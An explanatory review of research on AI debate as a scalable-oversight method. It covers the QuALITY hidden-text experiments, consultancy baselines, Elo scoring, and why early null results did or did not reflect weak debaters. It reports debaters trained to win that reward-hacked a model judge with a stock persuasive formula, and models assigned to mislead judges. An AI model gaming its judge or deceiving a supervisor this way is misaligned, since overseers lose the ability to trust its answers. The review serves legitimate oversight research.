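# Do stronger or debate-trained AI models overturn the early null results on debate?

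## How debate experiments measure a judge's accuracy

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two models argue for opposing answers (in some versions one proposes an answer and the other criticises it), and a judge reads the arguments and gives a verdict. The judge may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. Since 2018 researchers have been testing whether judges get more answers right this way. Some found that debate helped and others found that it didn't. Either result is easy to misread without knowing which score the researchers compared the judge's score with.

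Debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works when the raters can identify good outputs, but if they can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds just as good, training rewards the model for sounding true. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep working when the model knows more than the people checking it.

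### The 2018 proposal

The idea of debate comes from *AI safety via debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote at OpenAI in 2018. They begin with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are too hard for a person to demonstrate, but the person can still recognise a good result. On harder tasks, even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so they propose having a second AI look for it.

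In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information and so wins. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knows nothing about passport services and doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, only to follow a single line of argument until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

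"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, a liar facing an equally able opponent should lose. The hope is that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). The paper also draws an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with limited computing time who checks a single answer can settle the problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

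Real systems don't play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their hope for nearly perfect play was "far from a solid argument". They also described how training could go wrong. Both agents might become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that when one starts lying again, it wins for a while. Also in 2018, Leike and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether people could accurately judge a debate between agents better than them at persuasion and deception.

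The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method. A model debates copies of itself, with the judge's verdict as the reward, and gets better at winning over many rounds. After training, the user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) keeps this self-play setup and develops protocols in which the number of human judgements stays bounded no matter how long the models' computations run.

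Most experimenters have prompted existing models to debate, which takes less compute than training them, and counted how often the judge is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this an inference-only test. They treat it as a proxy for testing trained debaters, because the theory predicts accurate verdicts only once the debaters' training against the judge has converged. Results from untrained debaters therefore neither refute nor establish the 2018 proposal.

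### Hiding the text from the judge

To test debate, a researcher needs an answer key and debaters who know more than the judge. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have, as a substitute for better thinking.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest program won 85.2% of debates. The debaters were search programs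 with full access to the judge, so the trial approximated very strong play without any training. The results also depended on making the dishonest program name a false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest program won 74.4% of six-pixel debates.

The version with language uses a reading test. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To find the hard questions, they gave five people 45 seconds each with the text. The questions that most of the five got wrong make up the hard subset, about half of the total. Readers with unlimited time correctly answered 93.5% of a sample of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

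Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the hard questions into debates. They kept two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. Both debaters read the story, but the judge saw only short passages that they quoted. The stories are little-known science fiction, so the judge had almost no other information, and in 91% of debates initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. To limit how much of the story the judge saw, each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 of quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge chose when to stop and took a small scoring penalty for every extra round, because unlimited rounds would have let the debaters quote the whole story.

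In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program checks each quotation by searching for the same string in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks matches as verified, and the judge is instructed to trust nothing else. A debater can still pick a misleading sentence but can't pass off an invented one as verified. In a test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when the team removed the quotes and left only the arguments, but rose well above the normal version when they removed the arguments and left only the quotes. So a good part of what the judge gains in this setup may come from seeing the evidence rather than from the arguments.

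Using models as judges creates further measurement problems. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge preferred longer arguments and often favoured an answer because of its position on the page. They capped the length of arguments, since a debater could otherwise look skilled just by writing more, and had the judge read every debate twice, with the answers in swapped positions.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that earlier debate experiments mostly simulated a gap in ability with a gap in information. However carefully such an experiment is run, success at passing facts from someone who has read a story to someone who hasn't is only modest evidence that debate can help a weak reasoner follow a strong one.

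### What to compare the judge with

A score of 75% under debate means little by itself. Experimenters mostly compare it with one of two baselines.

Direct question answering is the simpler baseline. The judge gets the question and the two options, with no help from a stronger model. In the hidden-text setup, the judge is guessing or nearly so. Khan and colleagues measured 48% accuracy for a model judge and 60% for people. But Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported about 67% on 500 QuALITY questions for a "blind" model judge, which saw only the question and two options. Some studies also measure a ceiling, which is the judge's accuracy when it can read the whole text.

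Michael and colleagues introduced the other baseline, consultancy. One model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant must defend, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. The consultant gets twice the length allowance of a single debater, which keeps the amount of text per round equal. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a single expert sometimes tries to deceive a judge who can't check what it says.

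Later experimenters usually run the consultancy under both assignments and average the results:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

A judge is correct when it agrees with a consultant who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong, and its score is the average of its accuracy in the two cases. A judge that agrees 90% of the time regardless of the truth is correct in 90% of the first kind of case and 10% of the second, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. A judge that agrees 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 80% of the time when the consultant is wrong has accuracies of 95% and 20%, so it scores 57.5%. In general, the score is 50% plus half the difference between the two rates of agreement, so trusting the consultant more raises the score only if it widens that difference.

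That makes consultancy a harsh test of the judge, and so an easy baseline for debate to beat. The trusting judge in the first example would score 82% with a consultant who was right nine times out of ten (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a working AI system may well be right that often. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline because of the even split. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) instead lets the consultant choose its answer, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) assigns a separate consultant to argue for each answer.

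### Win rate and Elo

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, but a debater's skill can be measured without them by counting how often the judge picks that debater's answer. Khan and colleagues call the share of questions on which this happens the debater's win rate. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters debates every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and the win rate is the average.

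With twenty debaters it would be slow to play every pairing, so the team converts win rates into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If debaters A and B have ratings of that name, then

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal ratings give A a 50% chance of winning. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. Only differences between ratings count, so the researchers set one model at zero and fit the others relative to it. The ratings also depend on the judge, so a rating of 140 in one study can't be compared with a rating of 140 in another.

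Experiments measure a judge's accuracy under debate in a different kind of match, where a debater faces a copy of itself. This keeps a strong debater from beating a weak one regardless of which answer is right. A higher Elo rating therefore doesn't automatically bring higher accuracy. Khan and colleagues give each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If a debater's rating is 100 points higher for right answers, the right answer should win about 64% of its debates against its copy, which makes the judge's accuracy about 64%. If training then adds 200 points to both ratings, the debater should beat its former self about three times out of four, but the judge's accuracy should stay at about 64%. Accuracy rises only if training raises the rating for right answers more than the rating for wrong ones.

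Researchers plot judge accuracy against debater Elo and hope for an upward slope. Training debaters on the judge's verdict raises their win rate. If accuracy rises too, optimising debaters to win also moves the verdicts towards the truth. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Julian Michael describes that slope as what one wants from scalable oversight, and as evidence that it is safe to keep optimising the stronger model. A flat line would mean that greater debating skill doesn't make the judge more accurate, and a falling line would be worse, because training would be making debaters better at misleading the judge.

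### Three comparisons

*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) lists three measures of success: whether debate beats the judge alone, whether it beats consultancy, and whether accuracy rises as the debaters become more persuasive. Reports that debate "works" often don't specify which measure they use, and the measures can give different results within a single experiment.

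In a hypothetical experiment, a judge scores 80% alone, 58% with a consultant and 74% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by 16 points, but the judge is most accurate alone. If stronger debaters raise the debate score to 78%, accuracy increases with debater strength, as proponents of debate hope, but the judge still does worse with debate than alone.

Which baseline is informative depends on the setup. When only the debaters can read the text, a judge working alone often scores near chance, so a few verified quotes are enough to beat that score, and Khan and colleagues recommend comparing debate with consultancy instead. When the debaters are more capable than the judge but nothing is hidden, they recommend comparing debate with the judge's unaided accuracy. This baseline is harder to beat, because a judge who already knows most of the answers can be talked out of correct ones.

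Only a comparison between stronger and weaker debaters directly tests whether debate failed early on because the debaters were poor. Everything except the debaters' skill, including the judge and the questions, must stay the same. Debate's lead over consultancy can also widen because consultancy gets worse, so it can't replace this comparison. For example, if better models leave the judge's accuracy at 74% with debate, but more deceptive consultants lower it from 65% to 55% with consultancy, the lead grows from 9 to 19 percentage points.

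## The early null results and the claim that the debaters were too weak

Four early experiments, two from 2022 and two from 2023, failed to find the gains that supporters of debate hoped for. In the two later ones, language models wrote the arguments, so supporters can blame the models rather than the method. This reply, the weak-models defence, combines three claims that lead to different predictions.

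One proposed explanation for the early null results is that the debaters argued too poorly to help the judge, for instance by missing the best evidence or ignoring what the opponent had written. If so, the same judge should be more accurate with better debaters, even if the questions and rules don't change.

Another claim is that the null results were due to the judges. A judge that can't tell a sound rebuttal from an empty one gains nothing from hearing more sound rebuttals. If so, accuracy should stay roughly flat as the debaters improve, and rise when a better judge reads the same transcripts.

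The remaining claim is that nobody had trained the models to debate. Developers had trained them to be helpful assistants, which is poor preparation for defending an assigned answer against an opponent. If this explains the null results, a model trained on a judge's verdicts should make the judge more accurate than the same model does when it is only prompted to debate. An increase in the trained model's win rate wouldn't be enough to confirm the explanation.

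All three claims could be true together, but a result that supports one can count against another. For example, if accuracy stays flat while the debaters improve, poor debaters probably aren't the reason, though weak judges might be.

### Debates written by people

None of these claims applies to the two oldest null results, because no model took part in them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired people to write the arguments and other people to judge them. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explained that the group, at New York University (NYU), used human writers because language models of the time handled long texts badly, so skilled people would give a clearer idea of whether the approach was promising.

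The team chose 14 experienced freelance writers from 112 applicants. A writer read a text from QuALITY, usually a science fiction story, and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. Whenever a judge picked their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The final dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

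The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The team let them look at the story for only 90 seconds, while later experimenters hid it from their judges. The workers answered different questions under each of three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and the snippets, or with the story, the snippets and the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues split the accuracy figures by how they had picked the wrong answer. In the largest group, about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets added and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The order was the same in the other two groups (70.2%, 74.0% and 71.2% in one, 62.5%, 72.3% and 67.7% in the other). So the snippets helped, and the arguments added nothing. This null result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because judges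 who saw both the snippets and the arguments still scored one to five points higher than judges with only the story. A researcher who had run only those two conditions might have reported a small success for debate.

The team's main explanation was that neither writer had to answer the other's argument. Debate may be useful because debaters expose the flaws in each other's cases. The team also disliked the artificial time limit, although pilot runs with 60, 90 and 120 seconds had produced almost the same accuracy. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. These workers were no more or less accurate than the rest.

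Bowman thought that debate with a single turn would need an extremely careful judge, which the time limit ruled out, and treated the result as only very slight evidence against debate. Paul Christiano, one of the three people behind the 2018 proposal, commented on Bowman's post with a prediction. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and wrote that a failure there would be a significant finding about debate or about human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had tried debates about a short story with human debaters, was less hopeful about some kinds of question. When the dispute is over what a text implies, readers often can't say which words gave them their impression, and so they have nothing to put in front of a judge. (Barnes guessed that this wasn't what had gone wrong at NYU, and that the debates there were simply too shallow.)

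The group then added a second turn in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten professional writers wrote rebuttals to existing arguments. The team also found better judges by hiring 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes per judgement. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, and could abstain. For comparison, they answered other questions with the story and the snippets but no arguments.

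Judges were first paid in a way that made abstaining worthwhile when their confidence was below 60%. They gave the right final answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument. They gave the wrong answer 17.5% and 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. The team then changed the pay to raise the threshold to 75%. Right answers fell to 66.7% without arguments and 64.7% with them, and wrong answers fell to 13.7% and 13.3%. When abstentions were excluded, neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

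Bad writing is an unlikely explanation for the null result. Members of Parrish's team graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals from 1 to 10 by how close each came to the best case they could think of themselves. The average grades were between 7.1 and 7.9, and 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. Researchers aren't ideal judges of material from their own study, but these grades are still evidence that the writing was good enough. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the problem was the questions, some of which were about things like the mood of a story, where a reader can make a fair case for either answer.

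Models that were weak or not trained to debate can't explain these two null results, because people wrote and judged all the arguments. A defender of debate would have to attribute the results to the time limit, the short exchange, the questions or the judges' access to the story. One could call a hurried crowdworker a weak judge, but that weakness comes from the working conditions, and a better language model wouldn't fix it.

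### The same questions under different rules

The next experiment from the NYU group kept the human debaters and the QuALITY stories, but Michael and colleagues list three differences from the earlier studies. A debate could continue for as long as the judge wanted, so a debater always had to expect another reply. The judge could ask the debaters questions, but couldn't open the story. Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who can skim a story may learn more from skimming than from the debaters, and so give the debaters little attention.

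Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve of them were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. The researchers also had GPT-4 argue in some sessions, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 362 characters |
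| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 characters |

When people did the arguing, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04, so a gap this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the two formats were equally good). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The evidence isn't overwhelming, partly because the team only developed the consultancy baseline in June, after the mix of participants had changed. The p-value was also 0.049 after the team allowed for differences between judges, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

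Since people argued both in the experiments that failed and in the one that succeeded, better models can't explain the difference. The new protocol is the obvious explanation, but two other things also changed. The later study used competitive debaters, who may be better at this than the freelance writers in the earlier experiments. More importantly, the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to quotes helped judges, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing debaters helped more than a single consultant. The later study had no condition in which judges saw only quotes, so its judges might have done just as well with the debaters' quotes and without their arguments. In that case, the earlier null result would still hold under the new protocol.

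The mistakes in the human debates suggest that both debaters and judges could have done better. Judges got about 25 of the 154 debates wrong. In 46% of those, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before any rebuttals (some debates had more than one of these problems). The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Michael and colleagues took the missed evidence as a sign that more skilled debaters could raise accuracy. They added that the dishonest debater would become more skilled too, so only an experiment could show whether accuracy would rise.

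### GPT-4 as a debater

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate lost its advantage, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. The claim that the debaters were too weak fits this null result better than the others. The researchers hadn't trained GPT-4 to debate, and had only given it instructions and two example debates between people. Weak judges are a poor explanation, because judges from the same pool had scored 84% when people debated.

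There is plenty of evidence that GPT-4 argued badly. It gave the judge about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5.

GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers, which mattered as much for the comparison. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did, they accepted it only 13% of the time, so they were more accurate (87%) than when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%). In feedback sessions, participants shared ways to catch GPT-4, such as asking it to summarize the whole story, because it might give away the correct answer it was supposed to argue against. GPT-4's weaknesses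 therefore probably hurt debate in the comparison both by making the debates less informative and by making consultancy, the baseline, unusually easy to judge.

Michael and colleagues offered this explanation themselves, suggesting that GPT-4 may not yet have matched people at argument or deception. They thought its training to be helpful and honest might partly explain why it lied poorly, and acknowledged that they might not have worked hard enough on the prompt. They expected better debaters to make judges more accurate in debates, and better consultants to make them less accurate in consultancies.

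The transcripts support that explanation better than the accuracy figures do. Accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 debaters and 84% with human debaters, but with this many sessions the difference isn't statistically significant. The null result is also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from debate being about 15 points worse than consultancy to about 10 points better, which only just includes the ten-point advantage debate had with human debaters. Relative to consultancy, debate did 12 points better with people than with GPT-4, and by the same rough arithmetic a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Debater skill quite possibly made the difference, but the experiment was too small to show it.

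Even a clear difference between the results with student debaters and with GPT-4 would not have shown what caused it. The students read the stories more carefully than GPT-4 and were more willing to mislead, but they also had at least a year of practice at winning debates. Replacing GPT-4 with the students therefore changes both the debaters' ability and their training. To separate the two, someone would have to train one model to debate.

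### Training the debaters

Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate using a simple form of self-play, and the results appeared in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The model wrote an argument for each of the two answers to a QuALITY question. A judge, also a version of Claude 2 but without access to the story, then scored the answers. The reward for an argument was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, so whatever one side gained, the other lost. The experiment used 1,586 questions for training and another 500 for testing.

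The training worked in the sense that later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Writing up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that most convinced the judge, a method called best-of-N selection, raised the Elo ratings further. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the later arguments were generally better and used better evidence.

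Yet when Radhakrishnan plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, there was no strong trend in either direction. The model had learned to win, but the judge was no better at finding the truth. This comparison bears most directly on the claim that the debaters were too weak.

Training the judge did help. Radhakrishnan trained it alongside the debater to predict the correct answer from the two arguments, and its accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A blind judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had learned to get more out of the arguments, not just to guess better. Of the three claims in the weak-models defence, this favours the one about weak judges. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges did better than model judges under every protocol they tried, which also favours that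 claim.

Radhakrishnan didn't see the flat accuracy as much of a setback for debate, and thought it more likely reflected the capabilities of current models. That may be right, but it leaves open whether the debater or the judge was too weak, and how capable either would have to be before accuracy rose. Without those details, the same explanation could be given for any disappointing result. It can be tested only once someone specifies which model has to improve and which comparison should show the improvement.

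The design suggests at least two other explanations. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the argument over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each side write one speech without seeing the other's, so the model never practised answering a real opponent. The debates were also single-turn, much like those in which Parrish and colleagues had found that arguments written by skilled people added nothing to the quotes. One would expect a roughly flat line from that format, however good the debaters were.

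Part of the rise in Elo may instead have come from learning the judge's tastes. In early runs, before the judge was also being trained, the debater learned a formula that the judge liked. When arguing for the wrong answer, it conceded that the right one might seem correct at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured its own. This is reward hacking, which raises the debater's win rate without better informing the judge. Radhakrishnan reported that the problem went away once the judge was being trained as well. But the judge remained sensitive to persuasive skill. Accuracy fell sharply when the debater with the wrong answer was much stronger than its opponent, though less so with the most heavily trained judge.

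So the claim about training did not do well in its first test, but that test was limited, with 50 steps of training and no rebuttals. A year later, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael still thought models weren't very good at judging or debating. Michael expected debate to need a lot of human feedback, and the kind of investment companies already put into RLHF, before it could compete. By then the NYU group had trained its own debaters, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the upward slope that Radhakrishnan had looked for.

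## More persuasive debaters on hidden-text questions

Khan and colleagues tested the weak-models defence most directly. They had the same judge read debates by twenty debaters of different strengths, using the collection of stories on which GPT-4 had failed to give debate an advantage in 2023. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is good evidence that a debater's skill matters. People who judged debates between the strongest models also did better than people who heard from a single consultant. The team's own preliminary runs count against the explanation that GPT-4 was simply too weak in 2023, although the success with human judges suggests it.

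### Making weak and strong debaters

The team tried five language models as debaters and consultants: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. Each debate lasted three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so they could respond only to what the other had written in earlier rounds. Each argument had a 150-word limit, for a maximum of 900 words per debate. Consultants had a limit of 300 words per round, so their transcripts had the same maximum length.

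Before each argument, the model wrote notes that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. The prompt told it to list useful quotes there, and advised it to make its case in the first round, criticise the opponent in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Without this round-by-round advice, debaters often just repeated themselves.

In the main experiments, the team made the models more persuasive mostly by best-of-N selection, without training any of them to debate. In best-of-16, for example, GPT-4-Turbo reads each of the 16 versions of an argument beside a dummy reply in which the opponent only insists that it is right. GPT-4-Turbo doesn't see the story. The version that makes it most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate. Since GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, this method selects the arguments most likely to convince that judge.

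The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. This made debaters more persuasive, but not as much as best-of-N did.

The team made twenty debaters from four of the models (all but Mixtral) by varying the amount of selection and rewriting. Playing every pairing would have taken 190 matches, so the team ran a Swiss tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records. Each debater faced four others on 291 questions, and the team calculated Elo ratings from the win rates. The team then measured the judge's accuracy on 400 different questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. If both measurements had used the same questions, quirks of that set could have made a debater look both persuasive and informative.

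### Why the judge became more accurate

Each model was more persuasive when defending the right answer than the wrong one, and this gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings.

A likely reason is that the story usually contains better evidence for the right answer. A weak debater defending that answer often misses the evidence or makes up a quote that fails the check. A model that writes 16 arguments has more chances to find the passage that settles the question. Choosing the best of them also helps the debater with the wrong answer, but that debater has less evidence to find.

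In an invented example, a debater starts with a rating of 50 when it defends right answers and −50 when it defends wrong ones. When it debates a copy of itself, the right answer leads by 100 points and wins about 64% of the time. Selection then adds 150 points to the rating for right answers and 50 to the rating for wrong ones, so the debater beats other debaters more often whichever answer it defends. When it debates its copy, the right answer now leads by 200 points, and the judge is right about 76% of the time. The judge's actual accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo debaters at best-of-16 was also 76%.

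GPT-4-Turbo picked the arguments without being told which answers were right. It selected only for the judge's approval, yet accuracy rose. The 2018 proposal requires accuracy to improve without known answers, because debate is meant for questions that nobody can already answer.

The upward slope also appeared with judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, whose preferences had guided the selection. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates and were also more accurate with better debaters, though less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo throughout. In 2023, Radhakrishnan had found that accuracy stayed flat with a version of Claude 2 as the judge. Part of the difference may be the range of skill, since a trend is easier to see over a wider range. Radhakrishnan compared versions of a single model, while Khan and colleagues used debaters ranging from plain GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32, and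 found that the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than anything else.

At the top of that range, the relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy is hard to make out because the strongest debaters differed little in skill. In the tournament, selecting from more arguments helped the best model only slightly. Selecting from four arguments instead of using one let GPT-3.5-Turbo beat its unaided self 62% of the time, and Claude 2.1 60% of the time. Selecting from sixteen instead of four let Claude 2.1 beat its earlier version 56% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo only 53%, and GPT-4-Turbo did no better with thirty-two than with sixteen. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* calls the relationship ambiguous for models at the level of GPT-4.

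The slope shows that a judge learns more from GPT-4-Turbo than from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The tournament had no debater better than GPT-4-Turbo, so it can't show whether a judge would learn more from one. This limits what the slope can explain about 2023, when the debater was GPT-4.

Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker version of the same result using other models and a wider set of hidden-text tasks. Stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate, but the gain was smaller, and choosing the best of four arguments raised the debater's rating without significantly raising accuracy. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the 2024 tournament paper, considers choosing the best of N arguments a reasonable approximation to a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. Valentine adds that real training would push debaters much harder and spread their ratings further apart. The slope therefore applies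 to debaters under mild pressure to win.

### The comparison with consultancy

The team's headline scores come from its strongest setting, in which GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 selection. The model judge here is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed more than half the gap between guessing and reading.

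With consultants, by contrast, the model judge became less accurate as the team selected more persuasive arguments. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models start out good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing for falsehoods, so selection improves their arguments for the wrong answer more. The judge hears no opposing argument and can't tell whether the consultant is arguing for the right answer, so it accepts more false answers.

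This contrast is one of the paper's most striking results, but much of it comes from a judge that is too easily persuaded. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Because half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer by design, a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, and one that always agrees is right exactly 50% of the time. The downward slope is therefore partly arithmetic and would appear with any judge that consultants can persuade almost every time.

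In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 null result, welcomed the tournament as positive evidence but called its judge "way too exploitable" by consultants. This makes debate's 22-point lead over consultancy weaker evidence for debate than the rise in accuracy within debate, which doesn't depend on how the judge treats consultants.

The choice of judge also changed how much debate helped. The team gave identical transcripts to several model judges. In Valentine's summary, debate far outperformed the baselines with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, helped only slightly with Claude 2.1, and showed no clear benefit with GPT-3.5-Turbo. We would expect this if weak judges caused some of the early failures. But weak model judges can't explain GPT-4's failure in 2023, because people judged those debates.

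### The test with people as judges

The team recruited 30 people through a company that supplies annotators and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. This meant the selection didn't depend on knowing the answers to hard questions. In the main test, these 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions over four weeks.

Debate and consultancy each had a static and an interactive version. In the static version, human judges read a finished transcript (in static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant on the judge's behalf). In the interactive version, they could write to the models between rounds. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Overall, they chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Being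 able to question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

The 953 judgements provide less evidence than judgements on 953 separate questions would, because each question came up about 20 times, although the models wrote a new transcript each time. The interactive result is also only just significant. The advantage is convincing because it was consistent across experiments. The team had run seven smaller experiments while refining the setup, and debate did better in every one that included both formats. Accuracy with static debates was between 86% and 92% in all the experiments with GPT-4 models, including the main test.

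People were also fairly good at knowing when a debate had settled the question. They gave about two thirds of their static debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct.

The team then repeated the tournament's comparison on a small scale with human judges. The debaters were Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 (rated 79 by model judges) and GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 (−60), both rated below GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 (141). Human judges were less accurate on these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. This supports the claim that better debaters help human judges too, though the questions weren't the same.

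However, people were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters, even though Claude 2.1's Elo rating was much closer to GPT-4-Turbo's than to GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. An Elo rating from a model judge is therefore only a rough guide to how useful a debater will be to a person.

### What else had changed since 2023

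In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy when GPT-4 argued. A few months later, annotators judging GPT-4-Turbo scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. The ten-point gain for debate, with little change for consultancy, is what one would hope to see if the debaters had improved, but the two experiments also differed in many ways besides the model.

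| | 2023 test | 2024 main test |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | GPT-4, in a version that accepts long texts | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Choice of argument | No selection | Most persuasive of 16 |
| Prompt | Rules and two example debates | Rules, private notes and advice for each round, refined in trial tournaments |
| Length of debate | Judge decides and pays a penalty for extra rounds | Three rounds |
| Order of speaking | Together in the first round, then in turn | Together in every round |
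| Limit per turn | 750 characters, at most 250 of them quotation | 150 words |
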